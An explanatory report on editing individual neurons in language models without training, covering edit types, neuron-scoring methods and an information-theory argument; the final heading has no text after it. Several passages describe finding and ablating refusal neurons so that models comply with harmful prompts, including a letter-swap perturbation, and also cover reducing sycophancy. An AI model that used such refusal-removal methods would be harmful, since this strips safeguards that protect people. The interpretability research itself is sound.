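# Editing neurons to change a language model's behaviour without training

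## Neurons in a language model and ways to edit them without training

Neuron editing is a group of methods for changing how a trained language model behaves by altering a small number of its internal units. The usual method, fine-tuning, trains the model further on examples of the desired behaviour and can adjust billions of numbers inside it. Neuron editing needs no further training. A researcher identifies the units that matter for a behaviour, such as producing insults or inventing facts, then switches them off, weakens them, strengthens them or shifts them by a fixed amount. For instance, *The Tug of War Within* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which removes a small set of units tied to both fairness and privacy.

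### From tokens to neurons

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score for every possible next token. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers. Each layer contains attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward layer (called the MLP in many papers), which works on each token separately.

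Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stream after layer i as

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the output of attention and m(i) the output of the feed-forward layer. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can take out one component's addition without touching anything that earlier components added. Later layers then receive a different vector, so their outputs do change.

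Many current models use a gated feed-forward layer. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, give its formula as

h = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

y = W_down h

Here x is the vector that enters the layer, y is what the layer adds to the residual stream, and the three W's are learned matrices. The sign ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z) is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Each coordinate of h is a neuron, and its value on a given token is the neuron's activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, x has 4,096 coordinates and h has 14,336, so the model's 32 layers have 458,752 feed-forward neurons in total.

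Three strips of weights belong to neuron j. Row j of W_gate and row j of W_up determine its activation. Column j of W_down, written w_j below, determines what the activation does to the residual stream. Multiplying out the second formula gives

y = h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + h_3 w_3 + …

so every neuron adds one fixed vector in a varying amount. The activation alone is therefore a poor guide to a neuron's influence. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, point out that a highly active neuron can still have a negligible effect if its output weights are small. Papers that put the vector to the left of the matrix swap rows and columns: in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), switching off a neuron removes a row of the output matrix, which is the same operation as removing a column here.

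A tiny layer makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates and the layer has three neurons, and that one token produces these values:

| Neuron | Gate input (W_gate x) | Up value (W_up x) | Activation h_j | Column w_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.76 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.46 | (−1, 1) |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | −0.54 | (0, 1) |

The layer's output is 1.76 × (1, 0) + 1.46 × (−1, 1) − 0.54 × (0, 1) = (0.30, 0.92).

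Neuron 3 has a negative activation, so it pushes the stream in the direction opposite to its column. Negative activations are normal in gated layers, so one neuron can push the stream in opposite directions on different tokens. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) therefore counts each gated neuron as two features, one for each sign. Switching the neuron off removes both features.

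### The edits

Most papers use one or more of four edits. The table shows what each does to neuron 2 of the example, assuming a mean activation of 0.40, a scaling factor of 0.5 and an added constant of 1.

| Edit | New activation | Change in the layer's output | Output in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0 | −h_j w_j | (1.76, −0.54) |
| Replace by the mean μ_j | μ_j | (μ_j − h_j) w_j | (1.36, −0.14) |
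| Multiply by a factor α | α h_j | (α − 1) h_j w_j | (1.03, 0.19) |
| Add a constant c | h_j + c | c w_j | (−0.70, 1.92) |

Ablating a neuron means setting it to zero. Multiplying it by a factor between 0 and 1 damps it, and multiplying it by a factor above 1 amplifies it. Suppression means either ablation or damping.

The edits differ most on tokens where the neuron's activation is zero. For neuron 2, ablation and damping then change nothing. Adding a constant still shifts the stream by (−1, 1), whatever the text is about, and mean replacement shifts it by 0.40 × (−1, 1). Ablation and damping are more selective in this sense because they multiply the activation, so their effect is proportional to it.

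It is tempting to treat zero as the natural "off" position, but a neuron may rarely or never be at zero in ordinary text. Arora and colleagues note that zeroing is simpler than mean replacement but can give the model activations unlike any it normally has. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, turned this worry into a scale. They took pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the asserted fact, and measured a neuron's activation on each. If m is the midpoint of the two activations and Δ is the activation on the partner statement minus the activation on the original, then forcing the neuron to a value v amounts to a dose of

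λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the information about which statement the model was given, and −1 sets the neuron to its value for the opposite statement.

If a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, the midpoint is 2 and Δ is −2. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2, which goes well past "no information" and beyond the value for a false statement. If the neuron's average over a dataset is 2.5, mean replacement gives a dose of +0.5 and leaves half of the signal in place. Researchers might describe either edit as "removing" the neuron, although the two edits change it quite differently.

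Editing a neuron also affects later units. Ahmad and colleagues studied the instruction-following versions of Mistral 7B (v0.3), Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and found that one or two neurons in each model carried between 52.7% and 56.6% of the true-or-false verdict. They then examined 81 later units that an edit to those neurons could reach. In the unedited model, 52 of these units opposed the signal from those neurons, and their opposition weakened as the signal did. Another 16 moved in the same direction as the signal. The team chose the 81 units because their outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for neurons in general. But the result explains why removing a neuron can change behaviour by less than the neuron's own contribution would suggest.

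### Fixed edits and edits that need code

Multiplying an activation by α has the same effect as multiplying the neuron's column by α, because (α h_j) w_j = h_j (α w_j). In the example, halving neuron 2's activation from 1.46 to 0.73 gives 0.73 × (−1, 1) = (−0.73, 0.73). Leaving the activation at 1.46 and halving the column to (−0.5, 0.5) gives the same vector. This holds for every token and for any number of neurons at once. A researcher can therefore edit W_down once, save the file and run the model with ordinary software and no extra computation.

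The other fixed edits can also be made in the weights. To ablate a neuron, the researcher sets its column to zero. To add a constant c to its activation, the researcher adds a bias, which is a fixed vector added to the layer's output, of c w_j. To replace the activation with its mean μ_j, the researcher sets the column to zero and adds a bias of μ_j w_j.

It matters which weights the factor multiplies. *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) describes AurA, a method for reducing toxic language. AurA multiplies rows of the weight matrix in front of the non-linear function, along with the matching biases. In a gated layer, halving a row of W_up halves the activation exactly, but halving a row of W_gate does not, because SiLU is non-linear. When the gate input of neuron 2 falls from 1 to 0.5, its activation drops to 0.62, while half the original activation would be 0.73.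 AurA is still a fixed edit that needs no special software, but its factors are not interchangeable with factors on W_down.

Many experiments make fixed edits with run-time code anyway, because it is easy to switch on and off. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025), which studies models that control robots, overwrites chosen activations with a constant. The researchers used a forward hook to do this in OpenVLA, one of the two models, though the mathematics did not require one. A forward hook is a function that the software runs each time data reaches a particular part of the network.

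An edit that depends on the input or on the position in the text requires code that runs alongside the model. For example, the ablation in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* skips the first token, which tends to attract a large share of the model's attention. Changing W_down cannot do this because the model applies the same matrix to every token. In a pilot on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Pan and colleagues multiplied the 100 most active neurons in each selected layer by 1.5 and the next 400 by 1.2, which they could have written into the weights. Their main method, Q-NeuS, instead needs code at runtime because it computes a new factor for each neuron from the activations that the current question produces.

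### Single weights, steering vectors and learned features

Papers use the word "neuron" loosely. In the SPIN paper, Qian and colleagues use it for a single entry of a weight matrix, at row i and column j, and they edit entries in the attention matrices as well as the feed-forward ones. A feed-forward neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 12,288 such weights, 4,096 in each of the three feed-forward matrices, and setting one of them to zero cuts one connection. In the three-neuron example, zeroing the lower entry of column 2 changes the output from (0.30, 0.92) to (0.30, −0.54). Neuron 2 no longer affects the second coordinate but still affects the first. Editing 1% of weights is therefore not comparable to editing 1% of neurons.

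A steering vector, the main alternative to neuron editing, is a direction in the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these techniques, describes the common method. The researcher averages the residual stream over prompts that bring out a behaviour, subtracts the average over prompts that bring out its opposite, and adds some multiple of the difference while the model generates text. Adding c to neuron j adds c w_j to the stream, so this edit also applies a steering vector, but only along that neuron's column, whereas an averaged steering vector can point in any direction.

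Sparse-autoencoder features are also directions, but they come from a second network. Researchers train that network to rebuild the model's activations from a longer list of numbers, typically 16 to 128 times as long as the model's own vector, according to the survey. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the entries, which keeps most of them at zero on any given token. Each entry has a direction attached, which is the feature. Unlike a neuron, a feature is part of an approximation to the model, and that approximation has its own errors.

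### Why one neuron often has several uses

Researchers trained these extra networks because many neurons are hard to interpret. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. If each feature gets one of these directions, the features overlap slightly, and activating one looks like weakly activating some others. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, because two overlapping features then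 rarely appear together. A non-linear function can also filter out small amounts of interference.

In one experiment the team gave a network five features of different importance and only two dimensions to represent them in. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as the points of a pentagon.

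If we rotate the pentagon so that one feature lies exactly along the first dimension, setting that dimension to zero removes that feature. It also weakens the two neighbouring features by about 10% and the two on the far side by about 65%, because part of each was stored in the same dimension. No choice of dimension in this small network would remove one feature and leave the other four intact.

It is less clear how far this carries over to large models. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports strong superposition in actual language models, in quantitative agreement with a toy model, but it analyses the overall width of a model's representation rather than individual feed-forward neurons. There is reason to expect neurons to mix features somewhat less than the residual stream does,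 because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. The residual stream has nothing comparable.

Recent measurements partly support that expectation. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. They reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly with only about 200 neurons active as normal and the others held at their means. Doing the same with sparse-autoencoder features took about as many units. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons in Gemma 3 4B with the features of a transcoder, a trained network that imitates a feed-forward layer with sparse parts. They tested how distinct the texts that activate one unit are from those that activate another. The neurons scored about as well as the transcoder features at their strongest activations, but noticeably worse over their full range.

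Scaling a neuron by a fixed factor changes its weak activations along with its strong ones. A neuron with one clear meaning when strongly active may have several other functions when weakly active, and damping it will disturb those too. Zhang and colleagues' survey lists this as the main limitation of zeroing and scaling.

### What counts as training-free

An edit is training-free if no gradient update changes the model's weights and no trained component stays attached to the model when it runs. A training-free edit can still use gradients. A gradient measures how much the model's error would change if a given number inside it changed slightly, and computing one doesn't change the model. SPIN, which Qian and colleagues call training-free, meets this definition because it uses gradients only to score every weight, then sets the selected weights to zero once before deployment.

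Gao and colleagues' method comes closer to training. They trained a small classifier to predict from neuron activity whether an answer was false, and used its coefficients to choose neurons. The method still counts as training-free because the edit scales those neurons by a fixed factor between 0 and 3, and the edited model does not need the classifier. Even with training-free methods, researchers need examples of the behaviour to find the units, and they often choose the factor by trying several.

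Neuron-level fine-tuning does not count as neuron editing here because it involves training. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) selected about 3% of the feed-forward neurons in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B to reduce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, then trained only those neurons' weights. The selection step resembles the one in neuron editing, but gradient descent sets the chosen weights and can give a neuron a new role, whereas scaling a column of W_down can only make the neuron's existing contribution larger, smaller or opposite in sign.

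*LLM-CAS* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is outside the scope of this report because it relies on trained components, although it leaves the model's weights alone. It temporarily changes activations to correct false statements as they arise. One part of a controller, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward), picks a group of neurons, and a second part picks the type of change, such as noise, zeroing or scaling, and its size. Trained masks then narrow the change to particular neurons. Q-NeuS is also outside the scope because a trained network computes its factors. With either method, a good result could come from the choice of neurons or from what the add-on learned in training, and a test of the whole system cannot separate the two.

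## How researchers choose which neurons to edit

The most direct way to find the neurons behind a behaviour is to switch off each one in turn and see what changes. Zhang and colleagues call causal interventions of this kind the gold standard for locating a behaviour, but note that they require a lot of computation. Testing every feed-forward neuron in Llama 3.1 8B on only 16 prompts would take more than seven million forward passes (runs of the model over a text). Researchers therefore first score every neuron using a method that needs less computation, then intervene only on those that score highest.

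### Activation contrast

AurA, the method for reducing toxic language, starts from labelled text. Suau and colleagues took 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences from a collection of Wikipedia comments and ran the model on all of them. For each sentence i they recorded neuron m's largest response over the tokens t, measured before the non-linear function:

z_m(i) = max over t of z_m,t(i)

They then used this number as a toxicity detector and measured its quality by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random toxic sentence gives a higher value than a random non-toxic one. For example, if a neuron's values are 3 and 1 on two toxic sentences and 2 and 0 on two non-toxic ones, the toxic sentence has the higher value in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that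 is no better than chance.

AurA damps every neuron whose AUROC is above 0.5, using the factor

α_m = 1 − 2(AUROC_m − 0.5)

An AUROC of 0.75 halves the neuron's response, and an AUROC of 1 removes it. The scoring takes 2,500 forward passes and no gradients.

The weakness of this approach is that the AUROC depends only on how a neuron responds to text. A neuron might detect insults in a prompt very well but have little effect on the model's output.

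### Gradient scores

Gradients capture that dependence. Let L be the model's loss on an answer, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer, and let w be a single weight. If we approximate L near the current value of w by a straight line, the loss after setting w to zero is

L(0) ≈ L(w) − w × ∂L/∂w

The size of the change is therefore about |w × ∂L/∂w|. With a weight of 0.2 and a gradient of 3, for instance, zeroing the weight should lower the loss by about 0.6. SPIN uses this estimate. Qian and colleagues give the importance of the weight in row i and column j as

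I(i, j) = average over the data of |W(i, j) × ∂L/∂W(i, j)|

The data are question-answer pairs related to the behaviour. Scoring every weight in the model takes one forward pass and one backward pass (which computes gradients) per pair.

Qian and colleagues also give the formula without the absolute value, and say they compute this version in practice. If the product is +2 on one example and −2 on another, the weight scores 2 with the absolute value and 0 without it. Without the absolute value, a high positive score also means specifically that removing the weight should make the answers in the dataset more likely.

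The same estimate works for neurons, with the activation in place of the weight. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) scores a neuron by h × ∂P/∂h, where h is the neuron's activation and P is the probability of the output, and takes the largest value over all token positions.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, tested whether a neuron's score needs both activation and gradient. They applied eight scores to Llama 3.1 8B, grouped neurons that often scored highly together, and tested the groups on 852,263 prompts. A group counted as explaining a prompt if switching it off clearly changed the predicted next token, while switching off nearly all other neurons in the same layers preserved the prediction. Groups based on activation times gradient explained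 9.94% of prompts, and those based on the gradient alone explained 6.31%. Groups based only on activation explained between 2.53% and 2.74%, slightly less than the 2.91% for groups with shuffled members.

These results may not apply to AurA's score, because the activation scores in this test ranked neurons on one prompt at a time, while AurA's score compares two kinds of text.

### Integrated gradients

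A straight line can be a bad approximation of the loss. Suppose the loss is (w − 1)² and w is currently 1. The gradient there is zero, so the weight gets a score of zero, but setting the weight to zero would raise the loss from 0 to 1.

Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient along the path from zero to the current value. In the example, the gradient is 2(w − 1), which rises from −2 at w = 0 to 0 at w = 1, so its average is −1. Multiplying that average by the current value of w, which is 1, gives −1, exactly the loss now minus the loss after removal.

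Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, applied this to neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Their score for a neuron with activation h is

A = h × ∫ (∂P/∂h evaluated at activation s × h) ds, with s running from 0 to 1

where P is the probability of a token that indicates the risk, such as "Sure" for agreeing to a harmful request. They approximated the integral with 20 steps and used 200 prompts per risk. At one backward pass per step, that makes 4,000 backward passes, or 20 times the cost of a plain gradient.

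After ranking neurons, researchers still have to decide how many to keep. Meng and colleagues tried cutoffs from 0.1% to 5% of neurons, in steps of 0.1 percentage points, and intervened on the selected neurons each time. They chose the first cutoff after which none of the next five increased the effect by more than 1%. This left between 0.3% and 2.2% of neurons, depending on the model and the risk.

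### A sparse probe on neuron contributions

Gao and colleagues wanted neurons that distinguish false answers from true ones. They first measured each neuron's contribution to its layer with a ratio called CETT:

CETT_j = ‖h_j w_j‖ / ‖y‖

This ratio is the length of the vector that neuron j adds, divided by the length of the layer's whole output. Gao and colleagues describe it as the fraction of the information flow that comes from the neuron. But the ratios don't have to add up to 1, because the neurons' contributions can cancel each other. In the three-neuron layer from the previous section, the ratios are about 1.8, 2.1 and 0.6.

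The ratios then serve as inputs x_j to a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a false answer:

p = σ(θ_1 x_1 + θ_2 x_2 + …), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty λ(|θ_1| + |θ_2| + …). This L1 penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues kept the neurons with positive coefficients, whose contributions are associated with false answers. When several neurons carry similar information, the penalty may select one almost arbitrarily. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) found in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* that the selection shifts when the training sample changes.

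The data come from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The team sampled ten answers to each question and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. GPT-4o marked the tokens that contained the answer. The positive examples were the answer tokens of false responses. The negative examples were the answer tokens of true responses and all other tokens from both sets of responses, so that the probe would not select neurons involved in stating facts or in ordinary grammar.

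This method needs no backward pass through the language model, but it needs at least 20,000 sampled answers and a classifier with one coefficient per neuron. The team chose the λ that maximised the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's TriviaQA performance with the selected neurons suppressed, so the choice of neurons already depends partly on one effect of the edit.

### Perturbation probing

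*Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) combines a neuron's response with its effect on the output, without using gradients. It first expresses the behaviour as a single number. For refusals, this is the average score of first tokens such as "I" and "Sorry" minus that of first tokens such as "Sure" and "Here", and a positive number predicts a refusal.

The model computes each token's score by multiplying the final residual stream by a fixed vector for that token. The gap is therefore also a product of the final stream and a fixed vector d, the difference between the two groups' average vectors. A neuron that adds w_j to the stream moves the gap by an amount proportional to

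c_j = d · w_j

which Liu and colleagues call the structural coupling. They then run the model on a harmful prompt and on a version with two neighbouring letters swapped in a sensitive word ("metahmphetamine"). People can still read the word, but the model receives different tokens. The neuron's score is its coupling times its change in activation:

I_j = c_j × (h_j on the altered prompt − h_j on the original)

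For sycophancy, one prompt in each pair contains a wrong premise and the other a correct one. The method needs only a few pairs of prompts and two lists of tokens. For refusal, Liu and colleagues used 16 harmful prompts, which took 32 forward passes, plus about 150 more passes to test the selected neurons. The whole process took under ten minutes on one graphics processor for a model with 4 billion parameters.

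Calculating c_j takes little compute because it covers only the direct route from a neuron to the output and ignores anything later layers do with the neuron's contribution. In Gemma models, which rescale each layer's output before adding it to the stream, this simplification produced false positives in early layers. Liu and colleagues corrected for it by slightly raising and lowering each activation and measuring the difference, but that takes two forward passes per neuron.

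*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses attribution patching, which also starts from the difference in activation between two inputs but multiplies it by a gradient. The result includes a neuron's indirect effects on the output, but computing it requires a backward pass.

### Three rankings of the same neurons

The three-neuron layer shows how much these scores can differ. If it is the model's last layer, d = (2, 1), and we ignore the final rescaling, the couplings are 2, −1 and 1. In a last layer, the gradient of the gap with respect to an activation is c_j, so activation times gradient is h_j c_j. The activations on the altered prompt are invented for this example.

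| Neuron | Activation, original prompt | Activation, altered prompt | Coupling c_j | CETT, original prompt | Activation × gradient | Perturbation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 2 | 1.8 | 3.52 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.66 | −1 | 2.1 | −1.46 | −0.20 |
| 3 | −0.54 | −1.54 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.54 | −1.00 |

Each score ranks a different neuron first. Neuron 2 has the highest CETT because it adds the longest vector, though that vector works against refusal. Neuron 1 has the highest activation times gradient because it supports refusal the most. Neuron 3 has the largest perturbation score. Swapping the letters reduces the layer's contribution to the gap from 1.52 to 0.22, and neuron 3 accounts for 1.00 of that 1.30 drop.

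The best choice depends on the edit. Switching off neuron 1 on the original prompt lowers the gap by 3.52, whereas switching off neuron 3 raises it by 0.54. But neuron 1 is about equally active on both prompts and may well be active on harmless ones too. If it is, switching it off would change much more than the response to dangerous requests.

### Why the sign matters

If we rank these neurons by the absolute value of activation times gradient, the top two are neurons 1 and 2. Switching off both lowers the gap by 3.52 − 1.46 = 2.06, which is less than switching off neuron 1 alone. The unsigned score mixes neurons that promote a behaviour with neurons that oppose it, and switching off both kinds together cancels part of the effect.

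When Liu and colleagues switched off the ten neurons with the largest plain gradients in Qwen3.5-2B, the refusal gap grew by 31.6%, so the edit strengthened the behaviour it was meant to weaken. On Qwen3-4B, they ranked neurons by the size of their activation change alone and found that removing the top 50 did less than removing the top ten. They attribute this to neurons with opposing effects. But the ranking also left out how strongly each neuron is coupled to the output, so the sign of each neuron's effect may not be the whole explanation.

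Perturbation probing uses the sign less than its paper suggests. The algorithm combines each neuron's scores across prompts with a root mean square, which makes every score positive, and then ranks the neurons by size. The 50 neurons it selected on Qwen3-4B include 22 with positive coupling and 28 with negative coupling. Removing all 50 still weakened refusal. This is possible because the effect of ablation depends on the sign of c_j h_j, not just c_j, so a neuron with negative coupling and a negative activation supports refusal.

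Ranking neurons without regard to sign is less of a problem if the edit can differ from neuron to neuron. Meng and colleagues ranked neurons by the size of their integrated gradients, then used the sign to decide whether to raise or lower each activation. Researchers who plan to damp every selected neuron have to use the sign when choosing them.

### Perturbation probing compared with gradient methods

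Liu and colleagues compared their method with three gradient scores: the plain gradient, activation times gradient, and integrated gradients with 20 steps. They switched off the top 10 or 50 neurons from each ranking and measured the change in the refusal gap. A larger drop means the score found more influential neurons. The table shows the best of the three gradient scores in each case.

| Model | Best gradient score, 10 neurons | Perturbation, 10 neurons | Best gradient score, 50 neurons | Perturbation, 50 neurons |
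|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | −2.1% | +4.5% | −31.6% | −29.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | −40.7% | −56.2% | −51.7% | −61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −31.5% | −26.4% | −63.0% | −56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −48.5% | −50.7% | −64.1% | −58.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −18.7% | +3.6% | −49.4% | −33.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −25.2% | −10.7% | −43.4% | −30.2% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the better method depends on the model family: perturbation probing works better on Qwen and gradients work better on Llama. The Llama results clearly support this. The evidence for Qwen comes mostly from Qwen3-4B, since integrated gradients did better on Qwen2.5-7B with both 10 and 50 neurons, and on Qwen2.5-14B with 50. However, comparing perturbation probing with the best of three gradient scores favours the gradient methods, because a researcher would not know in advance which one to use. With 10 neurons, the plain gradient was the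 best of the three on Llama-3.2-3B and the worst on Llama-3.1-8B.

Indirect effects may explain the Llama results. On Qwen3-4B, the direct contributions of the top 50 neurons predicted the effect of removing them to within 3.7%. On Llama-3.2-3B, the actual effect was 11% larger than predicted for 50 neurons and 37% larger for 1,000. Unlike c_j, gradients account for what later layers do. The team did not include attribution patching, which would have been an informative fourth competitor because it compares two prompts, as perturbation probing does, and uses the gradient, as the other methods do.

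### First-token proxies

All the figures in that table are for the first token of the response. Testing this way takes less work because the researcher does not have to generate and judge whole answers. In unedited Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, the sign of the refusal gap matched the actual response on 94–100% of harmful prompts.

An edit can break this link. Removing the 50 selected neurons from Qwen3-4B cut the gap by 64% but mostly changed how the model worded its refusals. Liu and colleagues read the responses to 520 harmful requests. In 57% of them, the model replaced its standard refusal with a warning that the act was illegal or unethical. Another 18% were unclear, some of them beginning a story or an article on the requested subject. Only three responses complied, all with disclaimers.

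A smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, provided an even plainer example with ten neurons removed. When it was asked to confirm that London is the capital of France, its output began "Yes, that is correct", but continued that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris is the capital of France. A first-token measure would record this as agreement with a false claim.

The proxy can also lead to the wrong neurons. Liu and colleagues repeated their search at each of the first four tokens of the refusal "I can't provide". On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the neurons found at the first token made the model comply with none of 16 harmful prompts, but removing those found at the third token, "'t", made it comply with 14. Removing all four sets together made it comply with only one. On Qwen, the first token was the most useful of the four. When the team used an entirely different refusal token, only 30%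 of the selected neurons stayed the same.

### Testing the candidates

Researchers use a score to pick candidate neurons, but they must then intervene on those neurons to test whether they matter. In Qwen3-4B, Liu and colleagues compared the effect of removing their 50 selected neurons with that of removing 50 random ones from the same layers. Removing the selected neurons changed the refusal gap by 64%, while removing the random ones changed it by 0.2%. On 200 new harmful prompts, removing the selected neurons still cut the gap by 56.6%.

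The same procedure also produced many false leads. Liu and colleagues applied it to eight behaviours of Qwen3-4B and found high-scoring neurons for every one. Removing these neurons strongly affected refusal and sycophancy but had no effect on the other six behaviours, which included factual recall, arithmetic and the choice between English and Chinese. The ranking alone did not show which behaviours would be affected.

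A neuron can also matter even if removing it has little effect, because other neurons may compensate for its loss. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". They switched off nearly all other neurons in the six layers involved and then removed members of the group. Removing a particular set of three badly disrupted the prediction, but removing any one of the six hardly changed it, even the neuron that could produce most of the effect on its own. Testing neurons only one at a time would therefore have missed the whole group.

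High scores do not guarantee that a set of units is enough to produce a behaviour either. In *WASD*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-2B using units from a trained replacement for parts of the model. When they fixed the five highest-scoring units at amplified values and altered the input sentence, the model's prediction in a sentiment task stayed the same 41% of the time. They then searched by intervention, keeping a unit only if fixing it made the prediction more stable. This raised the figure to 92% with an average of 1.5 units. Some of the improvement was expected because the search optimised the same measure, but the highest-scoring units were clearly not the best set.

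Control neurons have to resemble the selected neurons in everything except the score. The 50 refusal neurons lie in the last seven of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers, so random neurons from the whole network would make a poor comparison. Meng and colleagues matched some of their controls on both layer and typical activation, because the same proportional change to a more active neuron changes the residual stream more.

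Even a well-matched random control leaves open whether other neurons would have worked just as well. Cavus and colleagues propose, but have not yet run, a harder test in which the control neurons' activity closely tracks that of the selected neurons. If editing the controls has the same effect, the neurons selected by the score can change the behaviour, but they are not the only ones that can.

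## The mutual-information argument for removing shared neurons

The scores in the previous section measure how much a unit matters for one behaviour. SPIN computes such a score twice, once on fairness questions and once on privacy questions. It then sets individual weights to zero if they rank near the top of both lists, except those that also matter for general capability. Qian and colleagues chose shared weights because they had observed that fine-tuning models to protect privacy made them handle fairness worse. They suspect the cause is superposition, where one weight serves both purposes, so training it for one would disturb the other. They also use a theorem to argue that removing shared units lowers the mutual information between the model's representations of fairness and privacy. The theorem is correct, but it is hard to apply to a language model.

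### Entropy, mutual information and conditional mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits, because we can usually guess the result.

The mutual information of X and Y is

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

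where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. If two people write down the result of the same fair flip, each note has 1 bit of entropy and so does the pair, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If they flip separate coins, the pair has four equally likely outcomes and 2 bits of entropy, which gives a mutual information of 0. There are also cases in between. If the second person hears the result over a bad phone line and gets it wrong 10% of the time, the two notes share 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

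Mutual information also equals H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once we know Y. Conditional mutual information is the same quantity for someone who already knows a third variable Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

I(X;Y|Z) can be smaller or larger than I(X;Y), though neither can be negative. If X and Y are both copies of a fair coin flip Z, then I(X;Y) = 1 bit, but I(X;Y|Z) = 0 because a person who already knows Z learns nothing about X from Y. If X and Y are independent fair coin flips and Z records whether they match, then I(X;Y) = 0, but I(X;Y|Z) = 1 bit because a person who knows Z can work out X from Y.

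### The theorem and its proof

Qian and colleagues split the fairness representation into two parts, X and Z1, and the privacy representation into Y and Z2. Z1 and Z2 are the coupled parts. The theorem is that if I(Z1;Z2|X,Y) > 0, then

I(X;Y) < I[(X,Z1);(Y,Z2)]

Dropping Z1 and Z2 therefore lowers the mutual information between the two representations. To prove it, we start from X and Y alone and put the coupled parts back one at a time. If a representation A gains an extra part B, its mutual information with C rises from H(C) − H(C|A) to H(C) − H(C|A,B). The increase is H(C|A) − H(C|A,B), which is the conditional mutual information I(B;C|A).

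Adding Z1 to X therefore raises the mutual information by I(Z1;Y|X). Adding Z2 to Y then raises it by the amount that Z2 reveals about X and Z1 together to someone who already knows Y. The same rule splits this amount in two: Z2 reveals I(Z2;X|Y) about X and, once we also know X, a further I(Z1;Z2|X,Y) about Z1. The result is an identity: the full mutual information equals I(X;Y) plus these three extra terms.

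No term can be negative and I(Z1;Z2|X,Y) is positive by assumption, so the sum is larger than I(X;Y).

For example, let X, Y and Z be three independent fair coin flips, with Z1 and Z2 both equal to Z. Each representation has 2 bits of entropy and all three coins together have 3, so the mutual information is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit. All of it comes from the term I(Z1;Z2|X,Y). If we remove Z from both representations, only the independent flips X and Y remain, so the mutual information is 0.

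### What follows from lower mutual information

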